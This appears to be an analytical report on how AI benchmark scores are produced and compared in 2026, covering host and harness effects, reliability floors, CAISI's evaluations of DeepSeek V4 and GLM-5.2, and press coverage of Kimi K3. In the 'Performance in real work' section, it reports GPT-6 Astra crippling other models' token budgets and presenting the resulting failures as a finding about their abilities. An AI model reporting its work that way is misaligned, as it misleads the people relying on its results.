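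An open-weight model's score also depends on which company hosts it. Epoch AI ran several of these models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut answers short, returned empty ones or rejected requests when busy, and they had more trouble with newly released models. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on the customer-service test tau-bench between its own interface and the common standard one.

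These faults nearly always lower scores. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, careless testing can make Chinese developers look further behind than they are. CAISI reduced this risk by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, using Z.ai's recommended settings and the compressed version that Z.ai appears to offer users.

### The coding scores of September 2026

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models within a few days in early September 2026. On DeepSWE, a test of agentic coding, the launch scores were 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. Marie (2026) pointed out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that someone who looked only at such numbers might conclude that Meta now had the best coding model and that Fable 5.1 was far behind.

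The four scores came from more than one experiment. Meta and Google tested their own models and took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard run by the company DataCurve. The score for Fable 5.1 comes from Anthropic's system card, and the same number appears in OpenAI's table. OpenAI reported its own model's highest score at any effort level. The companies disclosed only some of the other settings, so outsiders can't calculate how much each setting affected the scores.

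Other rows in the launch tables show how far such differences can go. Here are the scores that three companies published for the same two models:

| Test and model | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench (office work), Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench (office work), GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |

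OpenAI's footnotes explain part of the difference on OSWorld. OpenAI used the official settings on a subset of tasks that need no internet access, while Anthropic modified some tasks and their grading. On AutomationBench, Meta's scores for both models are about twice the other scores, which Marie attributes to some combination of version, harness, tools, budget and scoring.

Marie accepts companies quoting each other's scores, which can be fairer than running a rival's model badly. The problem is unequal effort, since a developer may search for the best configuration of its new model and then compare the result with an older or lower-effort score for a competitor.

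Comparisons are still informative when the same tester runs the models with the same set-up. Opus 5 beats Sol on AutomationBench in all three companies' tables, so the ranking seems reliable, although the lead ranges from 3.6 to 8.8 points. OpenAI's DeepSWE scores of 74.1% for Astra and 72.7% for Sol are also a reasonable measure of its own progress and suggest a small improvement at most.

Muse Spark's 1.3-point lead over Astra is much weaker evidence. Even with identical settings, the difference between two scores near 75% on a thousand tasks would have a standard error of about 2 points if the results were independent.

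The gap between Fable 5.1 and the other models is also doubtful. In OpenAI's table, Fable 5.1 scores below Fable 5 and Opus 5, two older Anthropic models, on DeepSWE but above both on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test. Either Fable 5.1 got worse at one kind of coding or the DeepSWE scores came from different set-ups. Epoch's software-engineering index also reverses the order of Fable 5.1 and Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 167 for Fable 5.1 and 164 for Astra.

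### What a model can do and what it does reliably

Good elicitation shows the best a model can do (its ceiling), but people who rely on the model every day also need to know the level it reaches every time (its floor). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both for 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

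The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times without tools. Kelly and colleagues used those answers to estimate how often a model would get at least one of 16 attempts at a family right (four per question), and how often it would get all 16 right.

| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
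| At least one of 16 attempts right | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| A single attempt right | 97.8% | 93.4% | 4.4 |
| All 16 attempts right | 92.4% | 73.7% | 18.7 |

The same answers from the same two models therefore support a gap of 0, 4.4 or 18.7 points. Requiring repeated success enlarges the gap because a single mistake fails the whole family. Measured in odds, the gap grows much less, from about 3 to 1 on a single attempt to about 4 to 1 on all 16.

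Mistakes cluster on particular questions. If they fell at random, the floors would be much lower. A model that is right 93.4% of the time would get all 16 attempts right on only 34% of questions, less than half of Fable 5.2's actual rate. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

More reasoning mainly raised the floor. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of getting all 16 right rose from 63.1% at low effort to 80.5% at high effort, while its ceiling stayed close to 100%. Two models can therefore look equal at the ceiling whatever the budget, but need different amounts of compute to be reliable.

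Several features of the test make the 18.7 points a poor estimate of a general gap. About 73% of all wrong answers came from misreading images. On image questions, Astra's floor was 90.2% and Fable 5.2's was 62.4%, but on reasoning and language questions the floors were 88.9% and 83.3%, with wide margins of error. Kelly and colleagues also counted refusals as failures, arguing that the questions are harmless. Counting refusals, cut-off answers and technical errors as correct would raise Fable 5.2's floor to 76.9%.

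How they chose the questions may matter more. They kept only questions that at least one model on a test panel got wrong. By the end, the panel had three Google models, three Anthropic models and one OpenAI model. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, this selection puts Google and Anthropic at a disadvantage.

A floor below 100% does not mean that a model does worse than people. Individual testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and all four testers were right on only 86 of 136. No person attempted each family 16 times, so the study has no human floor to compare with the models'.

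### Performance in real work

A model may also answer short questions reliably but do poorly on work that requires it to find the relevant information and decide what matters. Epoch AI tested this by having six models attempt 11 of its own staff's tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model. At 65%, someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. Hong and colleagues said they would have rejected or returned every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

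One of Astra's mistakes was a failure of elicitation. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer drew a simple one. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Removing such a task keeps the test demanding but lowers the average score.

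In November, Hong tested the next generation of models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch's composite index, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the models met Epoch's standard for employees, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and prefer their own output to better human work.

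Two models can therefore tie on an index and still differ substantially in usefulness, at least at one employer. But if November's test was as small as October's, two tasks that one model fully completed and the other completely failed would be enough to produce the 17 points. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the professional tasks set by Kan and colleagues, and its floor on Humanity's First Exam was much higher than Fable 5.2's. These tests differ on which model is more useful, so a buyer would do better to choose the test that resembles the intended work than to average the results.

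### The same settings or the best ones

Testers have to decide whether to give every model identical settings or each model the settings that suit it best. ARC Prize argues that giving every company the same minimal interface makes the comparison consistent. It also believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve its games under those conditions. Epoch AI adds that customising the harness for each model encourages testers to tune it to the test. It considers a standard harness usually enough for comparing models, and runs its own evaluations with consistent, documented settings.

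But identical settings can still put some models at a disadvantage. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning from one step to the next, so a harness that discards it tests them under conditions that ChatGPT users don't normally encounter. In July 2026, ARC Prize defended its standard settings as the fairer comparison. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the remaining disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked some features.

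Results from the best settings come closer to what a model can do for a skilled user, so they are better for estimating how dangerous a model could be or how far a developer has advanced. But the best settings are harder to apply fairly, because each developer knows its own model best and has little reason to tune a rival's, while an independent tester needs the time and money to tune them all. They aren't always more expensive to run. At maximum effort, Astra's run cost about $17,000 with the provider's harness and $26,000 with the standard one.

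A company that wants to use different models in its existing software should look at results with identical settings, because the software will treat every model alike. A company choosing between finished products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, needs results from those products with their usual harnesses and safeguards. To measure a capability gap between developers, it is better to test each model at its own best settings, provided that equal effort has gone into finding them for each model.

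Testers can also combine the approaches or report both. CAISI gave all models the same basic agent and the same budgets on most of its agentic tests, but followed Z.ai's advice on how to run GLM-5.2. ARC Prize now publishes results from both of its harnesses and labels them. Readers can see that Astra scored 36 points higher at maximum effort with its own company's harness, and can avoid comparing that score with a rival's result on the standard harness.

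## Evidence on how far published scores misstate the gap

Published scores can misstate a capability gap if they are inaccurate or if they come from an unrepresentative set of tests. Outsiders who checked for both problems found the scores mostly accurate. The choice of tests matters more, and it may have changed the apparent time lag for one Chinese model by several months.

### Whether the scores are accurate

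Epoch AI checked eight developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, against its own runs. For each developer, it used the best model it had tested.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
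| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed.

None of the eight differences was statistically significant. The lowest p-value was 0.32, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time. Epoch concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. It also found no sign that any developer had inflated a score by taking a majority vote over many attempts.

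On average, the seven developers that published their own scores reported 1.1 points more than Epoch measured, which is only about one standard error. The effect on gaps was also small. GPT-5 led DeepSeek R1 by 14.2 points in the developers' scores and by 12.8 in Epoch's. The five American scores averaged 1.6 points above Epoch's and the two Chinese scores 0.1 points above, so the published scores may have slightly exaggerated the American lead.

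Epoch's check could have missed moderate exaggeration, because a score had to be roughly 4 to 6 points off to count as significantly different. It also covered only one model per developer on one short test. That test is easy to rerun, so a developer that exaggerated its score would risk exposure. Epoch found no significant difference from Meta's GPQA-Diamond score for Llama 4 Maverick, for example, although Meta had used a different version of the model to get its LMArena rating. Agentic scores depend much more on the harness, so agreement on GPQA-Diamond is little evidence that they are equally reliable.

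### Published and unpublished benchmarks

Even if every score is accurate, developers may report mainly the benchmarks on which their models do well, or train their models for the benchmarks they report. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues looked for signs of either by estimating models' abilities twice, once from benchmarks that developers report and once from benchmarks that they don't.

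The researchers counted a benchmark as published if at least one of eight developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral) had ever reported a score on it. Unpublished benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so they excluded all benchmarks created before 2024. Nine published benchmarks remained, including SWE-Bench Verified, FrontierMath and the computer-use test OSWorld. They compared these with the ten unpublished benchmarks that had results for the most models.

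Abilities estimated from two separate sets of tests can be compared directly only if the sets share an anchor, a benchmark that belongs to both and fixes the scale. The researchers used each benchmark as the anchor in turn and averaged the results. The paper reports 20 anchors, although nine and ten add up to 19.

On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the published benchmarks. That is about a fifth of GPT-5's 0.56-unit lead over GPT-4.5 on the same scale. Ho and colleagues equate it with a sixth of a year of progress, or two months, which is consistent with the 0.69 units a year they measured after April 2024. At their long-run average of 0.55 units a year, it would be 2.6 months.

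To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers measured how much two arbitrary sets of benchmarks disagree. For each anchor, they randomly split the remaining benchmarks into two equal sets, added the anchor to both, and compared the estimated abilities, repeating this 100 times. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so random splits produced a difference at least as large as the real one about a fifth of the time. The paper therefore reports no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for the benchmarks they publish or report them strategically.

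With so few benchmarks, however, the test had little power to detect a modest effect. A real inflation of two or three months might not stand out from the random splits, yet it would matter in a dispute over whether a rival is four or seven months behind. Such estimates also depend on which benchmarks are included. The researchers re-estimated the pace of progress 100 times, dropping some benchmarks at random each time, and most of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. The ten best models at the time were within about 0.2 units of each other, which equals 3.8 months of progress at the faster rate and 5.6 at the slower.

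The test also averaged over all models, whereas a gap between two developers changes only if their scores are inflated by different amounts. Suppose eight developers had the same number of models each, and only one inflated its models' apparent ability, by half a unit, or 11 months of progress. The average would rise by only 0.06 units, well within the noise.

The analysis also could not detect when a developer left out a benchmark that its rivals report. If OpenAI had published a score on a benchmark and DeepSeek had not, the analysis counted the benchmark as published for both. Epoch's data would often include DeepSeek's result anyway, from Epoch's own runs or an outside leaderboard. The comparison is therefore better at detecting training toward popular benchmarks than at detecting omissions. Google DeepMind is one of the eight developers, and it also funded the work and employs two of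 its authors. The code is public, so others can repeat the analysis.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and published the results on May 1. According to DeepSeek's own benchmark results, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's tests, V4 performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

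CAISI ran V4 on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, so the disagreement does not come from a faulty installation or a false claim about that test. These are CAISI's results for V4 and two American models:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | V4 minus Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | +5 |
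| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% | +2 |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | +1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | −14 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 78% | 60% | 44% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% | −17 |

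On the first six tests, V4 averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%, so the two look equal. On the last three, V4 averages 40.7% and Opus 4.6 averages 56.3%. This split deliberately groups V4's three worst results, so the 16-point gap doesn't estimate the overall difference. But it shows that one tester using one set of methods can find both parity and a large gap between the same two models, depending on the tests.

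Across all nine tests, V4 trails Opus 4.6 by an average of 4.8 points. If DeepSeek had run these tests and published only its best five results against Opus 4.6, V4 would have appeared 1.8 points ahead. Anthropic could have picked the five tests that favoured Opus 4.6 most and shown a lead of 10.6 points. No selection could have put V4 ahead of GPT-5.5, which beat or tied it on every test.

CAISI used item response theory to combine results from 16 benchmarks into overall ratings of 800 for V4 and 999 for Opus 4.6. The difference means that Opus 4.6 has about three times V4's odds of solving a given task. V4's rating is not clearly different from that of GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model that scored 749 with a margin of error of 46 points.

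### Why V4 did worse on three of the tests

DeepSeek's report included none of the three tests, which explains how its results and CAISI's could both be accurate. DeepSeek didn't necessarily hide anything, since a developer that reported only the usual tests could have given the same impression of parity. DeepSeek could not have run PortBench because CAISI doesn't publish it, so the missing score doesn't meet this report's definition of selective disclosure. The other two tests are less clear, because the ARC Prize Foundation tests developers' models on ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond uses challenges from a public hacking platform.

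Part of the reason is that several of the usual tests are now easy, but that alone can't account for V4's results. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, Opus 4.6 had about twice V4's odds of success. If V4 were weaker by the same amount everywhere, it would have scored about 89% on SMT 2025, where Opus 4.6 scored 94%. Instead, V4 scored 96%. It is therefore either unusually good at competition mathematics for its general ability or unusually well prepared for these tests.

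Contamination could produce that pattern, since the mathematics problems are public and CAISI keeps PortBench private. V4's score is 30 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public. The drop is 19 points for Opus 4.6 and only 3 for GPT-5.5, but 32 for GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's small model. Since GPT-5.4 mini's score falls slightly more than V4's, the most likely explanation is that PortBench is harder and separates weak models from strong ones better. Contamination can't explain V4's low score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, because exposure to the public challenges would have raised it. Contamination may have raised V4's scores on the mathematics tests, but CAISI's results can't confirm this.

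Weak agent skills could explain only two of the three results. PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond require a model to carry out long tasks with tools, where an early mistake can ruin the rest of the task. But ARC-AGI-2, where V4 did worst relative to Opus 4.6, consists of self-contained puzzles. V4 was also only 5 points behind on SWE-Bench Verified, which does require a model to work as an agent.

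CAISI ran all nine tests itself, so differences between its settings and DeepSeek's can't explain the split. CAISI's settings could still have affected the models unequally. It used a generic agent that alternates between reasoning and calling tools, with the same token budget for every model. Epoch found that weaker models are more sensitive to the harness, so V4 might have gained more than Opus 4.6 from a better one. Rerunning PortBench with each developer's preferred harness would settle this. Reproducing the GPQA-Diamond score does not, because that test needs no agent.

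Most plausibly, V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6 at exam-style questions and substantially worse at unfamiliar or long tasks. Harness effects may have enlarged its deficit on the agentic tests, and contamination may have raised its mathematics scores. Neither easily explains the 17-point gap on ARC-AGI-2.

### Objections to the evaluation

Outsiders can't rerun PortBench or the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, which ARC Prize calls semi-private because a limited number of third parties may have seen the tasks. Secrecy protects a test from contamination, but readers then have to trust the tester. The protection may not be equal against all developers. Anyone who tests a closed model through its developer's service has to send the questions there, while CAISI could run V4 on its own machines. If any tasks leaked this way, American developers would have been more likely to benefit than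 DeepSeek. There is no evidence that this happened, and even if it did, V4 would still be 14 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is not secret.

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the US government has an interest in how American and Chinese models compare. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced a 2025 evaluation, said that security flaws and censorship in DeepSeek's models might pose risks to US national security. The government's interest is a reason to check CAISI's choices, as one would check a developer's. But CAISI has also published results that favour DeepSeek. It called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and found it cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, V4's cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

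The evaluator also chooses how to weight the tests. CAISI gave each of its five domains equal weight, so the three mathematics tests together count as much as ARC-AGI-2, the table's only test of abstract reasoning. Averaging the table's scores by domain puts V4 7.7 points behind Opus 4.6, compared with 4.8 points when every test counts equally. Weighting by domain is a reasonable way to keep mathematics from dominating the result, but counting every test equally would also have been reasonable.

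CAISI ran V4 on only some of the 285 CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges and used item response theory to estimate its results on the rest, giving a score of 32%. That method assumes that a single ability number predicts performance, so the score is poor evidence that V4 is especially weak at hacking. But only a very large error in the estimate would change the conclusion. To match Opus 4.6's average on the last three tests, V4 would have needed 79% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, more than GPT-5.5 achieved. On the other two tests alone, the gap is 16.5 points.

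A better complaint is that CAISI's chart contrasting its findings with DeepSeek's is itself an example of selective disclosure. The chart shows benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, on which V4 is roughly level with leading American models, alongside only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 lags. It does not show that V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine tests.

CAISI says in the caption that it committed to its full suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. That is a good defence of the eight-month estimate, which uses the full suite, but it doesn't justify the chart. Readers can correct the impression the chart gives by checking the full table, which is in the same document.

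Readers can verify the advance commitment only in part. CAISI refers to its 2025 report on earlier DeepSeek models for descriptions of five of the nine tests, so it evidently did not pick those five with V4's results in mind. V4 averages 90.6% on those five, and Opus 4.6 averages 90.2%. V4's whole deficit comes from the other four tests, which CAISI described in the V4 evaluation itself. Evaluators have to add harder tests as old ones saturate, and nothing suggests that CAISI added these four after seeing V4's results, but a dated public list of the tests would have proved that it chose them beforehand.

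### DeepSeek's own estimate

DeepSeek claimed less for V4 than its benchmark scores seemed to support. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes the company's technical paper, in which DeepSeek acknowledges that V4 trails the best models "by approximately 3 to 6 months". The paper compares V4's reasoning and agentic abilities with those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November and December 2025. DeepSeek's estimate of the lag differs from CAISI's by two to five months, while the lag that CAISI inferred from DeepSeek's data differs from CAISI's own estimate by six months.

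Both estimates are consistent with the longer record. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones on its composite index by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that V4 gave no evidence that the gap was shrinking, and Artificial Analysis also found the gap steady.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7%. Such a small percentage can be consistent with a lag of several months, because a percentage gap depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the leader scores 160 on an index like Epoch's and its rival scores 152. The rival is 5% behind, or about seven months at the leaders' pace of 14 points a year. If Epoch had chosen reference values 100 points lower, the same models would score 60 and 52, and the rival would be 13% behind, though neither its ability nor its lag in months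 would have changed. On the original scale, a gap of 2.7% would be almost four months. A reader can't convert a percentage into months without knowing the scale and the leader's pace.

### GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a useful check on the V4 results because it covers another Chinese developer and uses a somewhat different suite. CAISI no longer listed abstract reasoning among the domains in its results table, and it added ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University researchers in which models try to exploit flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

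According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its hacking abilities to those of Opus 4.6, then four months old. The averages below separate the six tests on which V4 had roughly matched Opus 4.6 from the other three in the July suite.

| Model | Mathematics, science and SWE-Bench Verified (six tests) | PortBench, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond |
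|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 88.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 63.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.0% | 67.6% |

GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by an average of 2.4 points on the six tests and 15 points on the other three. Most of the 2.4-point gap came from SWE-Bench Verified, where Opus 4.8 led by 12 points. GLM-5.2 was slightly ahead on two mathematics tests and on GPQA-Diamond.

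The same pattern appears between American companies. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by half a point on the six tests and by 14 points on the other three. Anthropic could have shown parity with OpenAI by publishing only the six, just as a Chinese developer could have shown near-parity with Anthropic. The six tests no longer separate leading models well, whoever made them, so when a model looks level on them but falls far behind on the others, that is not evidence of misconduct by its developer or of anything peculiar to Chinese models.

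Two of the three harder tests are public, which also makes contamination less likely to be the main explanation for GLM-5.2's deficit. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 17 points on ExploitBench and by 9 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. But all three tests are agentic, so the gap could still come from differences in agent skill or in how well the harness suited each model. On ExploitBench, CAISI adapted its agent to closely match the official version and gave each model up to 300 messages per task.

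Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" when the models used similar numbers of tokens. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but on PortBench it scored about 42%, well below even the older Opus 4.6 at 60% and no better than DeepSeek V4 at 44%. GLM-5.2 also wasn't close to Opus 4.8 in CAISI's results on the public SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI used fixed budgets rather than comparing the models at similar token consumption, so its results don't test Z.ai's claim exactly as worded, but they do show that the claim doesn't hold for software work in general.

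Z.ai published no results on hacking tests, which hid one of the areas where it had come closest to its American rivals. GLM-5.2 lagged by less in hacking than it did overall, so a reader who took the omission as a sign of weakness would have been misled. The omission also made the model look less dangerous, or simply untested.

A second government tested the same domain and got similar results. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models on 70 tests of narrow hacking skills. GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, as it did in CAISI's assessment, and V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. AISI put the two models four to seven months behind the closed models they resembled, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer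 on extended simulated attacks. Britain is an American ally and so not neutral, but AISI's figures make it harder to attribute CAISI's hacking findings to one agency's preferences. They do not verify the PortBench results or the overall rating.

### Estimates from the second half of 2026

Some measures show the gap closing quickly. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year. The gap fell partly because GLM-5.2 had reached the top of a global ranking in agentic coding. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about 18 points behind Opus 4.6 on the same kind of work, so the fall from 9% to 6% may depend heavily on which coding test was used. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of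 around 3%, again the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper and, like the US government, has a clear interest in the comparison.

Estimates of the gap in months have moved less. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports a four-month gap from a Mozilla study. Epoch AI's average for all open-weight models in the first five months of 2026 is also four months. The two estimates make nearly the same comparison because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but neither covers closed Chinese models.

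The shortest estimates came after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. The headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. Moonshot's published benchmarks, taken at face value, also seemed to suggest that Kimi K3 had caught up, but scaling01 did not accept them as conclusive. Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary index score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. CAISI's early rating of Kimi K3's hacking ability had a wide margin of error because it was based on only one benchmark, ExploitBench.

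Ahmed (2026) gives one of the longer estimates, warning in late November in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The article cites export controls on chips, the immaturity of Chinese alternatives, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. This estimate is a forecast of how those pressures will affect Chinese models, so it can't be averaged with measurements of existing models.

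| Source and date | What the estimate covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models on a composite index | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek, spring 2026 | V4 Pro and the best models | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro and the best American models | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | Performance of Chinese and American models | 6% |
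| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the American model it equals overall | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro in hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, 2026 | Chinese open-weight models | 4 months |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Leading Chinese and American models | Around 3% |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Possible future lag of Chinese models | Up to 9 months |

Excluding the forecast and the percentages, most of these estimates put the gap at four to eight months. Much of that range reflects differences in what they measure. CAISI's estimates of eight months for V4 and six for GLM-5.2 concern different models and partly different tests, so they don't show that the gap shrank by two months between May and July. AISI's comparison of its own results over time is better evidence of a narrowing gap, but only in hacking. The newest figures are not the most reliable, because no estimate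 from October or later combines a new Chinese model, a fixed suite and held-out tests, as CAISI's evaluation of V4 did.

Better measurement of the gap would not show how it would respond to a change in policy. On December 1, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that people who want American companies to slow down should ask how large the gap would be after a slowdown. They distinguish abilities that Chinese developers build with their own chips, staff and data from abilities that they derive from the United States, for example by distilling American models or using smuggled chips. If a large part of China's progress is derived, an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, and today's lag would be a poor guide to how soon they could catch up. If most of it is homegrown, a six-month lag could disappear after roughly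 six months of American inactivity, or sooner if Chinese progress is faster than American progress was.

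## How a narrow win is read as general parity

Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. In July, however, several news outlets reported that the gap had closed, in response to Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on July 16. Their argument can lead to a false conclusion even if every score in it is accurate. It starts with a model winning or tying on a test, then assumes that the test represents general capability and that the rival's best released model is the best it has. It concludes that the two developers are at parity (about equally capable in general) and that, because one of them used to be behind, it is catching up and may soon lead.

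Each of these steps is sometimes sound. K3 is a good case for checking them because Moonshot, the press, independent testers and two governments all described it within about a week.

### What Moonshot claimed

Moonshot AI wrote near the top of its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model's overall performance "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", which it named as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also listed a noticeable gap in user experience between K3 and those two models as one of K3's limitations.

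Moonshot could have claimed more for K3, since a simple count of benchmark wins puts it ahead of Sol. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published at launch, scaling01 counted 30 wins for K3 over Claude Opus 4.8, 19 over Sol and 12 over Fable 5. In the longer table that accompanies the downloadable model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, K3 beats Sol on 30 of the 44 benchmarks with scores for both, and Fable 5 on 15 of 41 (counting the score with tools where Moonshot gives two).

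That count would have been weak evidence, since eight of the 30 wins over Sol were by less than a point. It also depended on which tests were chosen. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the original 35 tested vision or agentic work. None of the 35 covered hacking, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and they included little serious mathematics.

Reporters picked up a different sentence from the announcement. Moonshot had tested several models on four tasks that involved speeding up kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a graphics chip. It wrote that K3 "performed competitively with Fable 5" and "substantially outperformed" Opus 4.8, Sol and GPT-5.5 on these tasks. Moonshot had already put K3 behind Sol overall, so the comparison can only be about kernels.

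### How the press described Kimi K3

Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) quoted both phrases on launch day without mentioning kernels, so readers would have taken them as a judgment of the models as a whole. *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, quoted the same sentence but prevented this misreading with a few extra words saying it was about "GPU kernel optimisation".

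Gordon also called K3 a "Mythos-level" model, after the restricted Anthropic model on which the company had based Fable 5. This extends the inference from Fable 5 to Mythos, on the basis of four kernel tasks on which K3 was level with Fable 5. But Mythos was best known for its hacking ability, which Moonshot's announcement did not cover.

The other main source for the coverage was the public leaderboard Arena, where K3 ranked first for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Gordon (2026) wrote in a second Fortune article, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, that an Arena benchmark had ranked K3 as "the best model currently available". That ranking covered only front-end coding.

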